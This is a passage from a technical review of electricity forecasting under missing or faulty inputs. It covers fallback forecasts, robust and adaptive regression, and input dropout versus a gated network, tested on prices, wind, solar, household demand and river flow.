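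The best last-resort forecast depends on what the forecaster is predicting. EnergyBench runs several candidates every day. The table compares their errors with the error from repeating last week's values, averaged over the six market zones (excluding Danish demand).

| Forecast | Price | Wind | Solar | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Chronos-2, history only | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
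| Repeat the previous day | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.91 |
| Repeat last week | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

OpenSTEF's weekly repeat suits demand, which differs between weekdays and weekends. For wind and prices, repeating the previous day is much better. A foundation model that uses only target history beats both for all four targets, so it is a good fallback to try before the seasonal forecast if the main model can't run. It requires no fitting in advance, but it needs recent history, and a simple copy has fewer parts that can fail.

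### When the value is present and wrong

Filling in a missing input and switching to another model both start only when the availability check finds a gap. A false value passes this check, so the main model uses it with its normal weight.

OpenSTEF's guide gives the example of a substation meter that freezes and keeps sending its last reading. OpenSTEF's flatline check looks for constant readings, but by default it detects only zeros, so a meter stuck at 42 MW passes unless the user changes a setting. Flagging readings that stay constant for much less than 24 hours causes false alarms, because some factories run at constant load and solar panels can produce a steady output on overcast days. The false zeros in the Danish demand forecasts lasted about 13 hours, so a 24-hour threshold would have missed them.

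A program can also compare each value with the guess it would have used to fill a gap, and reject the value if the two are too far apart. This check works better when the guess is more accurate. In the linear wind example, the guess for the weather estimate has a typical error of 0.87 standard deviations. On an average day, a false zero two standard deviations below the mean is only 2.3 typical errors from the guess, so a rule that rejects values more than three typical errors away would accept it. If data from a second weather service reduced the typical error to 0.3 standard deviations, the same false zero would be almost seven typical errors away, and the rule would reject it. However, the rule could also reject a correct forecast on a day when the two services strongly disagree.

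## Can a model be fitted so that missing inputs do limited harm?

A forecaster can prepare for missing inputs while fitting the model, instead of filling gaps or switching models when inputs fail to arrive. Most work on this uses robust optimisation, which chooses the model weights whose worst result, across a stated set of combinations of missing inputs, is least bad. Keeping these weights fixed makes forecasts less accurate when nothing is missing. Newer methods adjust the weights to the inputs that have arrived, which avoids most of that loss of accuracy.

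### The regression and its budget

Ordinary regression finds the weights with the smallest average error on past data, where every input is usually present. Stratigakos, Andrianesis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resilient Energy Forecasting*, instead look for the weights with the smallest average error when the most damaging inputs are absent. With absolute errors, the problem is:

minimise over w the maximum over α of (1/n) × Σᵢ | yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ (1 − αⱼ) xᵢⱼ |, where Σⱼ αⱼ ≤ Γ

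Here yᵢ is the outcome in hour i, xᵢⱼ is the value of input j in that hour, and wⱼ is the input's weight. αⱼ is 1 if input j is absent and 0 if it is present, so an absent input contributes zero to the forecast. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful set of absent inputs for given weights, and the outer minimisation chooses the weights that minimise that harm. Kariniotakis (2024) calls the method "feature-deletion robust regression" in the workshop slides *Renewable energy forecasting*.

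The budget Γ is the largest number of inputs that may be missing at once. At Γ = 0, fitting the model is ordinary regression. As Γ rises, the best weights rely less on any single input and more on inputs that can replace each other. Inputs that always arrive, such as the hour and the weekday, don't count towards the budget. If Γ equals the number of inputs that can fail, the model has to give a tolerable forecast from the calendar and a constant alone, so it makes little use of the other inputs.

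Limiting the number of missing inputs describes real faults only roughly. In the earlier example of ten inputs from three suppliers, an outage at one weather service removes four inputs, so the forecaster needs Γ = 4. But that budget covers all 386 patterns with up to four inputs missing, while supplier outages can cause only eight patterns. Guarding against the rest makes the weights more cautious than necessary. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, an earlier paper on sorting items into classes, uses a more flexible budget that gives each input an importance value and limits the total importance an opponent can remove.

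### Turning the worst case into a linear programme

Standard fitting software can solve linear programmes, in which the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are linear, but it can't solve a maximisation nested inside a minimisation.

The direct way to fit such a model is to list the possible patterns of missing inputs, then minimise a number t, subject to the condition that the average error under each pattern is at most t. This method is exact and works well when inputs go missing by supplier in only eight patterns. It is impractical when 24 inputs can each go missing separately, which allows 16.8 million patterns.

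A more compact programme lets the missing inputs differ from hour to hour. Suppose a model forecasts 50 MW for one hour, with three inputs contributing 30, 15 and 5 MW, and the outcome is 48 MW. If two inputs can be missing (Γ = 2), the worst case removes the 30 and the 15, which leaves a forecast of 5 MW, 43 MW too low. In general, the worst under-forecast is the original shortfall (outcome minus forecast) plus the Γ largest contributions.

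For any number p that is zero or more, each contribution is at most p plus its excess over p, if any. The sum of the Γ largest contributions is therefore at most Γ × p plus the sum of all the excesses. This bound is exact when p equals the Γ-th largest contribution. In the example, p = 15 gives 2 × 15 + 15 = 45 MW, the sum of the two largest contributions, 30 and 15 MW.

The worst case is therefore the smallest value of a linear expression, so the solver can choose p at the same time as the weights and needs no inner maximisation. The full programme minimises the average of the worst-case errors tᵢ under these constraints, for every hour i and input j:

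- tᵢ ≥ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ) + Γpᵢ + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ, with pᵢ + qᵢⱼ ≥ wⱼxᵢⱼ
- tᵢ ≥ −(yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ) + Γp′ᵢ + Σⱼ q′ᵢⱼ, with p′ᵢ + q′ᵢⱼ ≥ −wⱼxᵢⱼ
- all p, q, p′ and q′ are zero or more

The variables q hold the excesses. The first line covers forecasts that are too low and the second covers forecasts that are too high, which can happen when an input with a negative contribution goes missing. For a quantile forecast, the programme multiplies the right-hand side of the first line by τ and that of the second by 1 − τ.

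This programme is too cautious because it allows different inputs to be missing in each hour. Suppose two inputs contribute 30 and 10 MW in one hour and 10 and 30 MW in the next, and the forecast is exact when both are present. If the same input is missing in both hours, the errors add up to 40 MW. If the larger contributor is missing in each hour, they add up to 60 MW. The programme guards against the 60 MW total, although a real outage usually removes the same input for hours.

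Stratigakos and colleagues developed three solution methods, all of which lead to linear programmes. The programmes differ in how easy they are to solve and in how cautious the resulting forecasts are.

### Tests on price, demand, wind and solar

Stratigakos and colleagues tested their regression on forecasts of electricity price, demand, wind output and solar output. When inputs were missing, it was more accurate than imputation and about as accurate as refitting the model without those inputs. *Making Energy Forecasting Resilient to Missing Features* (Stratigakos, Andrianesis and colleagues, 2022) also compared an earlier version with models that penalise large weights and models that use randomisation. The robust regression lost the least accuracy overall, and it still performed well when the single most important input was missing. Both results held for single-value and quantile forecasts.

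Refitting is hard for robust regression to beat, because it gives each pattern of missing inputs its own best weights. Robust regression is therefore useful mainly when there are too many patterns to prepare a model for each.

According to Stratigakos and Andrianesis, the 2024 method fits separate weights for each number of missing inputs. The model therefore uses ordinary regression weights when every input is available and cautious weights only when some are missing. A single set of cautious weights could hardly have performed as well as refitting.

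### Two sensors that report the target exactly

A small example shows why fixed weights cause errors when inputs can go missing. Two sensors each report the target exactly, but an absent sensor reads zero, and at most one can be absent. If the forecast is the sum of the two readings, each multiplied by a weight w, it equals 2w times the target when both sensors are present and w times the target when one is absent.

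As a share of the target, the error is 2w − 1 when both sensors work and 1 − w when only one does. Both errors are one third at w = 2/3. Any other pair of weights has a larger worst-case error. If either weight is below two thirds, the error is more than one third when only that sensor works. If neither is below two thirds and one is above, the forecast overshoots by more than one third when both work. The table shows the forecasts for a target of 90 MW.

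| Sensors present | Weights of 1/2 each | Weights of 2/3 each | Weights that adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 MW | 120 MW | 90 MW |
| One | 45 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW |
| None | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |

The cautious weights miss by 30 MW in every hour with at least one working sensor, even when no sensor is absent. Weights of one half miss by 45 MW, but only when a sensor is absent. A forecaster who wants the lower average error should therefore use the cautious weights only if a sensor is absent in more than two thirds of all hours.

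The budget must also leave the model at least one input. If Γ were 2, the worst case would be the last row, where the forecast is zero whatever the weights are. Many different weights would then have the same worst-case error, so minimizing that error would not single out good ones.

With adaptive weights, each sensor has a weight of one half, plus another half if the other sensor is absent, so the forecast is exact whenever at least one sensor works. In general, an adaptive model uses the weights w + Dα, where the vector w holds the weights used when no input is missing, α marks the absent inputs, and D is a table of corrections. The entry in row z and column j of D is added to the weight of input z when input j is missing.

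*Adaptive Optimization for Prediction with Missing Data* (2024), by Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, describes a series of regression models that range from filling every gap with the average to refitting for every pattern of missing inputs. With 24 inputs, correcting the weights linearly according to which inputs are missing requires a table of 576 numbers, while refitting requires 16.8 million sets of weights.

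Linear corrections cannot always eliminate the error. With a third exact sensor and up to two sensors absent, the best fixed weights are one half each, and the worst-case error is half the target. The best linear corrections start each weight at 2/7 and add 2/7 for each other sensor that is absent. The forecast is then 6/7 of the target when one or three sensors are present and 8/7 when two are, so the error is always one seventh of the target.

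Splitting the patterns of missing inputs into two groups, by whether the first sensor is present, removes the error. When it is present, the model gives it a weight of 1 and ignores the others. When it is absent, two sensors remain, and linear corrections are exact for two sensors. In real data, the hard part is finding which splits matter.

### Learning how to group the patterns

Grouping patterns by the number of missing inputs mixes harmless faults with serious ones. For a forecast 15 minutes ahead, a wind plant's own latest reading matters far more than another plant's. If the loss of either reading falls in the same "one input missing" group, both cases share weights that suit neither. Stratigakos and Andrianesis avoid this with an algorithm that learns their ten groups from data.

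The algorithm starts with all the patterns in one group and fits two sets of weights, one that gives the smallest error when nothing is missing and one that gives the smallest worst-case error. The gap between these two errors, divided by the smaller one, shows how much the group could gain from a split. The algorithm finds the input whose absence does the most harm and divides the group by whether that input is present. It then splits the group with the largest remaining gap in the same way, and continues until it has ten groups or the gaps are negligible.

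For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, the algorithm first split on whether the plant's own latest reading was available. Before the split, the worst-case squared error was about 60 times the error with complete data. When the reading was present, the worst case fell to three or four times the complete-data error, and the algorithm did not split that group further. When it was absent, the algorithm split next on whether the latest reading was available from an adjacent plant with closely matching output.

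The model keeps both sets of weights for each group. If only the inputs that define the group are missing, it uses the set fitted for that pattern. For any other pattern in the group, it uses the cautious set. When no inputs are missing, the forecast is therefore the same as an ordinary model's.

To find the worst case, the program removes one input at a time, always the one that raises the error most. With 24 inputs this takes at most 300 trials (24 + 23 + … + 1). The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error with those inputs missing, and searches again. The search can overlook a set of inputs that do harm only when they are all missing, so the cautious weights are approximate.

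The same procedure works for neural networks, with a separate table of corrections for each layer. Earlier methods for neural networks had to repeatedly solve a mixed-integer problem during training. Such problems include yes-or-no variables and are much slower to solve.

### The wind tests

Stratigakos and Andrianesis tested the method on eight neighbouring wind plants in northern New York, with a total capacity of 1,127 MW. They fitted the models on half of the data from 2018 and tested them on the other half, forecasting the output of one 100 MW plant. The data were complete, so they removed readings at random. At each 15-minute step, a plant whose previous reading had arrived lost the next one with a probability of 5%, 10% or 20%. If the previous reading was missing, the next was also missing with a probability of 0%, 80% or 90%. The table shows the long-run share of missing readings,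 calculated from these probabilities.

| Average length of a gap | 5% chance of a new gap | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 75 minutes | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 2.5 hours | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Carrying the last value forward beat the learned groups only in the top row, and only slightly. The next table gives the root mean squared error, in percent, with complete data and in the harshest case, where 67% of readings were missing. It also shows how much lower the error was with the ten learned groups than with 25 groups based on the number of missing inputs, averaged over all nine cases.

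| Forecast horizon | Linear, complete data | Neural, complete data | Linear, learned groups, 67% missing | Gain over count-based groups (linear) | Gain over count-based groups (neural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 39% | 32% |
| 1 hour | 8.0 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 22% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 12.1 | 11.7 | 14.5 | 8% | 4% |
| 4 hours | 16.7 | 14.7 | 18.4 | 7% | 4% |

Missing readings matter less at longer horizons. Four hours ahead, the linear model lost only 1.7 percentage points with two thirds of the readings missing, because at that horizon it relies mostly on the weather forecast. Careful grouping also matters less at longer horizons, and the neural versions gained less from it than the linear ones.

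A few groups are enough to limit the harm from missing inputs. In the harshest case, forecasting 15 minutes ahead, the linear model had an error of 16.1% with one group, 7.5% with twenty and 7.4% with a hundred. With two groups it was already more accurate than carrying the last value forward, and with five it was more accurate than with the 25 count-based groups.

The weather-based input never went missing in these tests, so the results apply to lost measurements a few hours before delivery. They don't show how well the method works when a weather run fails to arrive before a day-ahead auction. The gaps were also unrelated to the wind, unlike the failures that storms cause.

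The simulated gaps were much more frequent than the real ones that Tawn and colleagues measured, but the average real gap was about as long as those in the bottom row. For a typical wind farm, the learned groups would probably help a lot during rare long outages but barely change the yearly average error.

### When the absence itself contains information

The robust methods train on complete records with some inputs deleted, so they treat hours with missing data as ordinary hours. But if storms tend to cut the data link, those hours are windier than usual. *Probabilistic wind power forecasting resilient to missing values* (Wen, 2023) presents a neural network that trains on records with real gaps, so it can use this relationship between missing data and wind.

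The network produces quantile forecasts and has two parts. The first processes the inputs with fixed weights and adds constants that depend on which inputs are missing. The second calculates the lowest quantile and adds zero or more to get each higher one. If the 10% quantile is 20 MW and the next two increments are 15 and 30 MW, the median is 35 MW and the 90% quantile is 65 MW. Building the quantiles this way prevents them from coming out in the wrong order, as they often do when a separate model produces each one.

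A wind farm might produce 40 MW on average, but have a data link that fails mainly in storms, when output averages 80 MW. If the farm's reading were the only input, a model trained by deleting readings from complete records would forecast about 40 MW when the reading is missing. A model that learns a separate constant for missing readings would forecast about 80 MW. That forecast is accurate only if the cause of the gaps stays the same. If a technician disconnects the link on a calm day, the model will greatly overestimate output.

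Wen's network also needs no imputation or refitting. Wen tested it on a public set of wind data, using only past output as input. In some tests values were removed completely at random, and in others the chance of removal depended on the value itself. Wen reports a better continuous ranked probability score than the other methods compared, including the robust regression and an earlier method by the same group. The network's stated probabilities were also reliable, especially when gaps depended on the missing values. Wen chose the rules that created the gaps, and gaps at a real wind farm may not follow such rules.

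*Adaptive Optimization for Prediction with Missing Data* compares two adaptive methods with other methods. All performed about equally well when data were missing at random, but when they were not, the adaptive methods were better by up to 10% on synthetic data and up to 2% on real data. Nobody can tell from the data alone which case applies, because that depends on the missing values. An adaptive model is therefore a sensible precaution, although the gain on real data was small.

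Wen objects mainly that the 2024 robust regression assumes some inputs never go missing and requires the forecaster to set how many can. Wen's network avoids both, but it needs past records with enough gaps of each kind. A company that has just installed new meters has no such records, though it could still use the robust methods, which need only complete data.

### What caution costs

Worst-case fitting gives a rare pattern of missing inputs as much influence as a common one. In the New York tests, the model with one fixed set of cautious weights gave almost every measurement a weight close to zero and relied on the weather-based input and a constant. It would have ignored good readings nearly all the time to protect against an event that might happen a few hours a year. Using separate weights when all inputs are present avoids this loss of accuracy on normal days, but some loss remains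 when a minor input is missing and the model falls back on cautious weights. A forecaster who knows how often each pattern occurs could instead minimise the average error across patterns, weighted by frequency. Randomly hiding inputs during training does roughly the same thing.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the method. A year of hourly data with 25 inputs gives the compact linear programme about 456,000 constraints, compared with 17,520 for an ordinary regression on absolute errors. *Making Energy Forecasting Resilient to Missing Features* includes an algorithm that breaks large programmes into smaller ones. Learning ten groups takes about 20 model fits for each forecast horizon, two at the start and two for each of the nine splits. All of this happens in advance, so when a forecast is due, the software only has to look up the right group.

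### Why a false value gets past these methods

Adaptive weights change only if the program marks an input as absent. In the example with two sensors, suppose one sensor sends a false zero and the program marks it as present. The adaptive model keeps its normal weights of one half and forecasts 45 MW for a target of 90 MW. The cautious fixed weights give 60 MW, a smaller error, because they were chosen for missing inputs that count as zero, and a false zero has the same effect on the forecast.

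That protection does not cover other false values. If the faulty sensor reports 180 MW instead, the cautious weights forecast 180 MW and the adaptive ones 135 MW. The fixed weights make the error worse because they add up to more than 1. It is safer to combine an adaptive model with a plausibility check, so that the program marks rejected readings as missing and the weights change. False readings that pass the check can still distort the forecast.

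Noisy inputs need different methods from missing ones, because a slightly wrong weather forecast is still worth using. *An Adaptive Framework for Robust Energy Forecasting under Concept Drift* (2026) pairs an ordinary regression with a small model that learns continuously from new data and supplies the regression with extra inputs, so the forecast can adjust without a full refit.

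## Does hiding inputs during training protect a forecaster better than a built-in gate?

Robust regression prepares a model for the worst pattern of missing inputs. Developers of neural networks more often hide inputs at random during training, so the model learns to forecast without them. They can also build in a gate meant to shut out bad covariates. In a July 2026 comparison on electricity prices, hiding inputs worked better, and the gate stayed more than half open even when every covariate was missing. The gate's fallback path did reduce the damage in some tests. The comparison used only simulated faults.

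### Hiding covariates at random

Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, describe a method that takes one line of code. At each training step, the program drops each covariate with probability p, independently of the others. It sets a dropped covariate to zero over its whole length, both the past values and those for the period ahead, and scales up the covariates that remain. For covariate k with values xₖ, the model receives:

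x̃ₖ = mₖ × xₖ / (1 − p), where mₖ is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise

After training, the model receives all covariates unchanged. Hu and Ai drop covariates with probability p = 0.3 and first scale each one to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a zero stands for an average value. If tomorrow's demand forecast is 2 standard deviations above its mean, the model receives 2/0.7, or about 2.86, in 70% of training steps and 0 in the rest, which averages 2. The model gets no signal that distinguishes a dropped covariate from one at its average value.

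The scaling gives some protection against wrong values as well as missing ones. If a target exactly equals its only covariate, the correct weight is 1, but a linear model trained with dropout at 0.3 and scaling learns a weight of 0.7. If noise as large as the covariate's own variation then gets into the input, the squared error is 0.58 with the smaller weight and 1 with the correct one. When the covariate is accurate, the smaller weight gives a squared error of 0.09 instead of 0.

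Without the scaling, the weight would stay at 1, and dropout would do nothing against noise in this example. *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, deliberately leaves the scaling out because its aim is to handle inputs that are truly absent. A complete set of inputs is then one of the cases covered in training.

### A gate with a fallback

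For comparison, Hu and Ai built a gated model called BoundEx. One part of the network turns the target history into a list of numbers, h, from which the last layer calculates the forecast. Another part uses the covariates to calculate a scaling γ and a shift β for those numbers. The gate g, between 0 and 1, mixes the original and adjusted versions:

output = (1 − g) × h + g × (γ × h + β)

The last layer is linear, so the model's forecast is the same mixture of two forecasts, one from the target history alone and one adjusted for the covariates. If the first is €50 per MWh and a faulty demand forecast raises the second to €250, the model forecasts €170 with g = 0.6 and €60 with g = 0.05. With g = 0 it ignores the covariates.

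This structure gives a mathematical bound:

distance between the forecast and the closed-gate forecast ≤ g × s × σ × distance between the adjusted numbers and h

Here s is a scale taken from the recent target history, and σ is the largest factor by which the last layer can stretch its input. The bound holds for any covariates, including deliberately forged ones, and halving g halves the bound.

The bound doesn't set a fixed limit, because γ and β are unrestricted and the last distance can be arbitrarily large. Hu and Ai note that restricting γ and β would fix the limit. The bound also doesn't make g fall when the covariates are bad, since the network learns g from data. The closed-gate forecast comes from a network trained with the covariates, so it could be worse than the forecast of a model trained on target history alone.

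### The corruption test

Hu and Ai tested both ideas on hourly electricity prices from Nord Pool, Belgium, France, Germany and PJM, a market in the eastern United States. They also used the daily water level of a Chilean reservoir and ten-minute measurements from a weather station in Jena. Each model used the last 168 values to forecast the next 24.

They trained BoundEx and four published neural networks with and without dropout, five times each from different random starting points. PatchTST, a network that uses only target history, provided the history-only floor. At test time the covariates were in one of four conditions:

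- Clean: the covariates as recorded.
- Noisy: random noise added, with the same standard deviation as the covariate itself.
- Shifted: the covariates moved in time by 3 to 24 steps.
- Missing: every covariate set to zero.

The faults affected past and future covariates but never the target history. The table shows the average squared error on prices as a percentage above (+) or below (−) the floor, first without dropout and then with it.

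| Model | Clean | Noisy | Shifted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | −28 → −26 | +32 → +3 | +25 → −8 | +24 → −4 |
| BoundEx (gated) | −17 → −12 | +29 → +11 | +1 → −1 | +28 → +4 |
| TimeXer | −18 → −17 | +34 → +25 | +19 → +7 | +28 → +13 |
| iTransformer | +16 → +10 | +62 → +31 | +61 → +31 | +52 → +35 |
| CrossLinear | +16 → +17 | +62 → +32 | +49 → +24 | +51 → +29 |

Dropout reduced the error of all five models under all three kinds of fault. DAG, a network that learns correlations over time and between inputs, had the best result. On clean data, dropout raised its squared error only from 0.255 to 0.259. The differences look smaller in root mean squared error, where dropout brought DAG under noise from about 15% above the floor to about 2% above.

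The evidence from iTransformer and CrossLinear is weak, because both were worse than the floor even with clean covariates. CrossLinear also failed to train properly in two of its five runs in Belgium and France, and Hu and Ai kept those runs in the averages.

With dropout in both models, DAG had less error than BoundEx in all five markets on clean data, in four under noise, in four with the covariates missing and in three with the covariates shifted. In Belgium, BoundEx did better under every kind of fault. Hu and Ai report that DAG's lead is statistically significant over 25 pairs of runs, but the five runs in each market share one test period, so the pairs are not 25 independent tests.

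The clean results don't show what a day-ahead bidder could achieve, because the paper lists day-ahead auction prices among the covariates, and these are published only after gate closure.

### Why the gate stayed open

BoundEx's gate should close when the covariates are bad, but its value, g, changed little. In the price markets, when the model was trained with dropout, g averaged 0.73 on clean data, 0.66 under noise, 0.73 with shifted covariates and 0.60 with all covariates missing. Without dropout, g fell slightly further when all covariates were missing, to 0.55. On the reservoir data, it rose under noise, from 0.35 to 0.39.

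BoundEx's design probably explains part of this. It calculates a gate value for each covariate from that covariate alone and averages these values to get g. A demand forecast misaligned by six hours still looks like a normal demand forecast, and the gate doesn't compare it with anything else. Training also did little to make the gate close, since the covariates in the training data were either correct or zero. Hu and Ai tried adding a penalty for an open gate, but even the strongest penalty only reduced the error under noise from 29% to 27% above the floor.

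They conclude that BoundEx is robust because its adjustments do little harm. Dropout pushes γ towards 1 and β towards 0, so the adjusted version stays close to the original even when the gate is open. A gate triggered by an alarm about recent forecast errors would not have to recognise a bad covariate from its values.

### What the fallback path adds

In another experiment, Hu and Ai removed the fallback from BoundEx, so the adjusted numbers replaced h completely. They trained both versions with and without dropout. The table shows squared error relative to the floor, in percent.

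| Version of BoundEx | Prices, noisy | Prices, missing | Reservoir, noisy | Reservoir, missing | Weather station, noisy | Weather station, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +81 | +87 | +166 | +67 | +69 | +70 |
| Fallback only | +29 | +28 | +2 | −3 | +26 | +39 |
| Dropout only | +26 | +24 | +116 | +83 | +38 | +36 |
| Both | +11 | +4 | +3 | −3 | −1 | −4 |

On the price data, the fallback and dropout helped about equally, and the two together worked much better than either alone. On the reservoir data, nearly all the improvement came from the fallback. But removing the fallback made the model much worse even with clean covariates and no dropout, raising the reservoir error from 9% below the floor to 44% above it, so these comparisons probably overstate the fallback's benefit.

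Hu and Ai argue that a bound isn't necessary, because DAG has none and, with dropout, had less error than BoundEx on average in all three domains. That claim is well supported. However, DAG was also more accurate on clean data without dropout, and nobody added a fallback to it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a gated DAG trained with dropout would be better still.

Dropout also did less for DAG outside the price markets. On the reservoir and weather data, DAG's error without dropout was already 8% to 19% below the floor under every fault, and dropout improved most of those results by one to three percentage points. With shifted covariates at the weather station, however, dropout raised DAG's error from 19% below the floor to 13% below it, and iTransformer's from 107% above the floor to 138% above it.

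### Choosing the dropout rate

All the results above use a rate of 0.3. Hu and Ai also tried other rates on DAG and BoundEx. The table shows squared error on prices relative to the floor, in percent.

| Rate | DAG, clean | DAG, noisy | DAG, missing | BoundEx, clean | BoundEx, noisy | BoundEx, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −27.5 | +32.2 | +23.7 | −16.5 | +28.9 | +28.3 |
| 0.1 | −27.5 | +17.3 | +8.6 | −15.1 | +17.1 | +9.7 |
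| 0.3 | −26.1 | +3.4 | −4.3 | −11.9 | +11.3 | +3.6 |
| 0.5 | −24.2 | −2.8 | −8.8 | −3.8 | +11.0 | +3.5 |
| 0.7 | −21.9 | −6.2 | −10.4 | +11.7 | +13.1 | +4.0 |

DAG became more robust at every step and lost little accuracy on clean data. BoundEx gained almost nothing beyond 0.3, and at 0.7 it was worse than the floor even with correct covariates.

The best rate depends on how often faults occur. Compared with a rate of 0, a rate of 0.3 raises DAG's error by 1.4 points on a clean day and lowers it by 28 points on a day without covariates, so it reduces average error only if more than about 5% of days lack covariates. If 2% do, a rate of 0.1 is better than both 0 and 0.3. It doesn't measurably increase error on clean data, and it removes almost two thirds of the excess over the floor when the covariates are missing.

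A forecaster who notices that the covariates are missing can also switch to a history-only model, whose error is the floor by definition. Dropout at 0.3 gains only about 4 points over switching. It helps much more when covariates are noisy or shifted, since these pass an availability check.

The sweep also shows that PatchTST's error was too lenient a floor for DAG. With all covariates missing, both models had only the target history to use, yet DAG trained at a dropout rate of 0.7 had 10% less error. DAG's own history-only floor must therefore be at least that low. Compared with that floor, the error of DAG trained at 0.3 was still about 7% higher with missing covariates and 15% higher under noise. Dropout greatly reduced the harm from bad covariates, but DAG would have had less error if it had ignored them.

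Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *FTimeXer* on hourly emissions from three American power plants. They hid single values instead of whole covariates, at rates from 10% to 50%. A rate of 30% was best at all three plants and reduced the mean absolute error by 3% to 4%. They added no faults to the recorded data, so the gain suggests that hiding inputs can improve training in general, but it doesn't show what would happen in an outage.

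### How realistic the faults are

The corruption test adds noise as large as the covariate's own variation, so the corrupted series has a correlation of only about 0.71 with the true one. Day-ahead temperature forecasts track actual temperatures far more closely. Hu and Ai tested only this noise level, whereas Kaljevic and colleagues tested a range of levels on demand forecasts.

Dropout sets covariates to zero during training, so models trained with it have an advantage when tested with every covariate set to zero. With three covariates and a dropout rate of 0.3, all three are zero in 2.7% of training steps. The weather-station data have 20 covariates, so the chance of dropping them all at once is practically zero. On those data, dropout still took BoundEx from 39% above the floor to 4% below it, so the protection extends to a case that training did not contain.

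In real outages, the past covariates are usually complete and only the newest weather run is missing or wrong. Neither the training nor the test included this case, and Hu and Ai leave hiding past and future values separately to future work. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) explains why this case is different for foundation models, which infer the relation between covariate and target from the history they receive. In its experiments, degrading past and future covariates together brought the error close to that of a model that ignores covariates. But if only the future covariates are bad, the model infers a relation from the history that no longer holds, and relying on it can make the forecast worse.

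### Solar panels with real weather forecasts

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Style Pretraining for Scalable and Transferable Distributed PV Forecasting*, trained a network on 340 solar sites in Ningbo, China, and tested it on 139 others. They used the weather forecasts available when each solar forecast was due. One version of the network always received the complete weather forecast in training. For another, they hid random pieces of the inputs with probability 0.3, and the network had to reconstruct the hidden pieces as well as forecast solar output. The table shows the root mean squared error one day ahead, as a percentage of capacity.

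| Weather forecast at test time | Always complete in training | Pieces hidden in training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| 30% of it hidden | 15.7 | 13.7 |
| None | 20.0 | 18.6 |

Hiding parts of the input during training improved accuracy even when the weather forecast was complete. When 30% of the forecast was missing, the error rose by about 1%, compared with 8% for the other version. A gap in a weather forecast is easy to fill when the surrounding hours are present. Without any weather forecast, both versions did 38% worse. Hiding inputs during training can't restore information that no other input contains, and a failed download usually removes the whole forecast.

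### Homes with most inputs missing

Dhruva, Siddique and colleagues (2026) present *RESCAST-100K*, a data set of about 100,000 simulated American homes, and test forecasts of the next day's electricity use. They trained four networks to handle missing inputs by hiding each weather variable with probability 0.6 and the thermostat settings with probability 0.9. They also hid most of the facts about the building, but never past electricity use. The table compares these networks, tested with inputs missing, to ordinary versions with complete inputs. Errors are root mean squared, as a percentage of average use.

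| Network | Ordinary version, complete inputs | Trained for missing inputs, inputs missing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMixer | 42.1 | 43.5 | 3% |
| TimeXer | 40.4 | 42.1 | 4% |
| LSTM | 40.4 | 46.8 | 16% |
| Transformer | 38.6 | 48.5 | 25% |

All four networks lost accuracy when inputs were missing, and the one that was best with complete inputs became the worst. Choosing a model by its score on complete data could therefore be a mistake if inputs often fail. The LSTM and the Transformer received a marker for every missing value, while TSMixer and TimeXer received only a filler value. TSMixer and TimeXer lost less accuracy, but the networks differ in many other ways, so the markers may have had nothing to do with it.

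Dhruva and colleagues did not test an ordinary network with inputs missing, so their results can't show how much the special training helped. Some of the increase comes from the lost information itself. The simulator also calculated each home's heating and cooling from the same weather data that the models received, which makes that data more useful than a real forecast would be.

### Rivers and several weather products

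A forecaster with several similar sources copes better when one is missing. Gauch and colleagues forecast the flow of 531 American rivers from three weather data sets, which all describe the same rain and temperature. They hid single days and whole data sets during training. When one or two data sets were missing at test time, their best models performed almost as well as models trained specifically for the remaining ones. The specialised models were usually still better, but the difference was too small to matter much in practice.

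Gauch and colleagues compared three ways of handling missing inputs. The first replaces missing values with zero and adds a marker. The second, the masked mean, processes each data set separately and averages the results for those that have arrived. The third uses an attention mechanism to learn how much weight to give each data set, much as a gate would. The masked mean was best by a small margin, and Google's flood forecasting system uses it. The learned weights mostly stayed close to one third each, so the result was close to a plain average. Gauch and colleagues suspect that learned weights would be more useful if the sources differed more in quality.

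Built-in handling of missing inputs can also help without any hiding in training. *AsyncCouple-Flow* (2026) presents a model for weather and traffic that leaves absent data sources out of its calculations. It already coped better with missing sources than conventional models, and hiding sources in training improved it further. With two sources missing, its mean absolute error was 1.22, compared with 1.29 for the best conventional model with complete inputs. The model only has to leave out sources known to be absent, while BoundEx's gate had to recognise bad data from the values.

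The river results apply only partly to the grid. River flow depends on rain over many past days, and the three data sets describe past weather, so one missing day does less harm than it would to a day-ahead wind forecast. A wind forecaster who uses runs from three weather services could expect losses as small as those for rivers when one service fails. If all three fail together, as in an outage at a shared provider, the loss would be more like the 38% seen in solar forecasts without any weather data.

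## What happens when the power system changes after deployment, and how can a model keep up?

A model fitted on past data stays accurate only while demand and prices respond to the weather and the calendar as they did in that data. Refitting it every month is usually enough for slow changes such as the spread of rooftop solar. After a sudden change like the 2020 lockdowns, forecasters need a method that updates the model using each day's error. Neither approach helps much in a record cold spell, because the recent data contain nothing like it.

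### Slow growth of solar panels, batteries and data centres

Rooftop panels lower the demand that a grid operator measures on sunny days. In the Dutch example given earlier, a model fitted before the panels went up would now forecast sunny midday demand roughly 11 GW too high. That error grew gradually as more roofs got panels, and no single day would have looked abnormal. Batteries change prices just as gradually by charging at midday and discharging in the evening, which narrows the price gap between those hours that older models learned.

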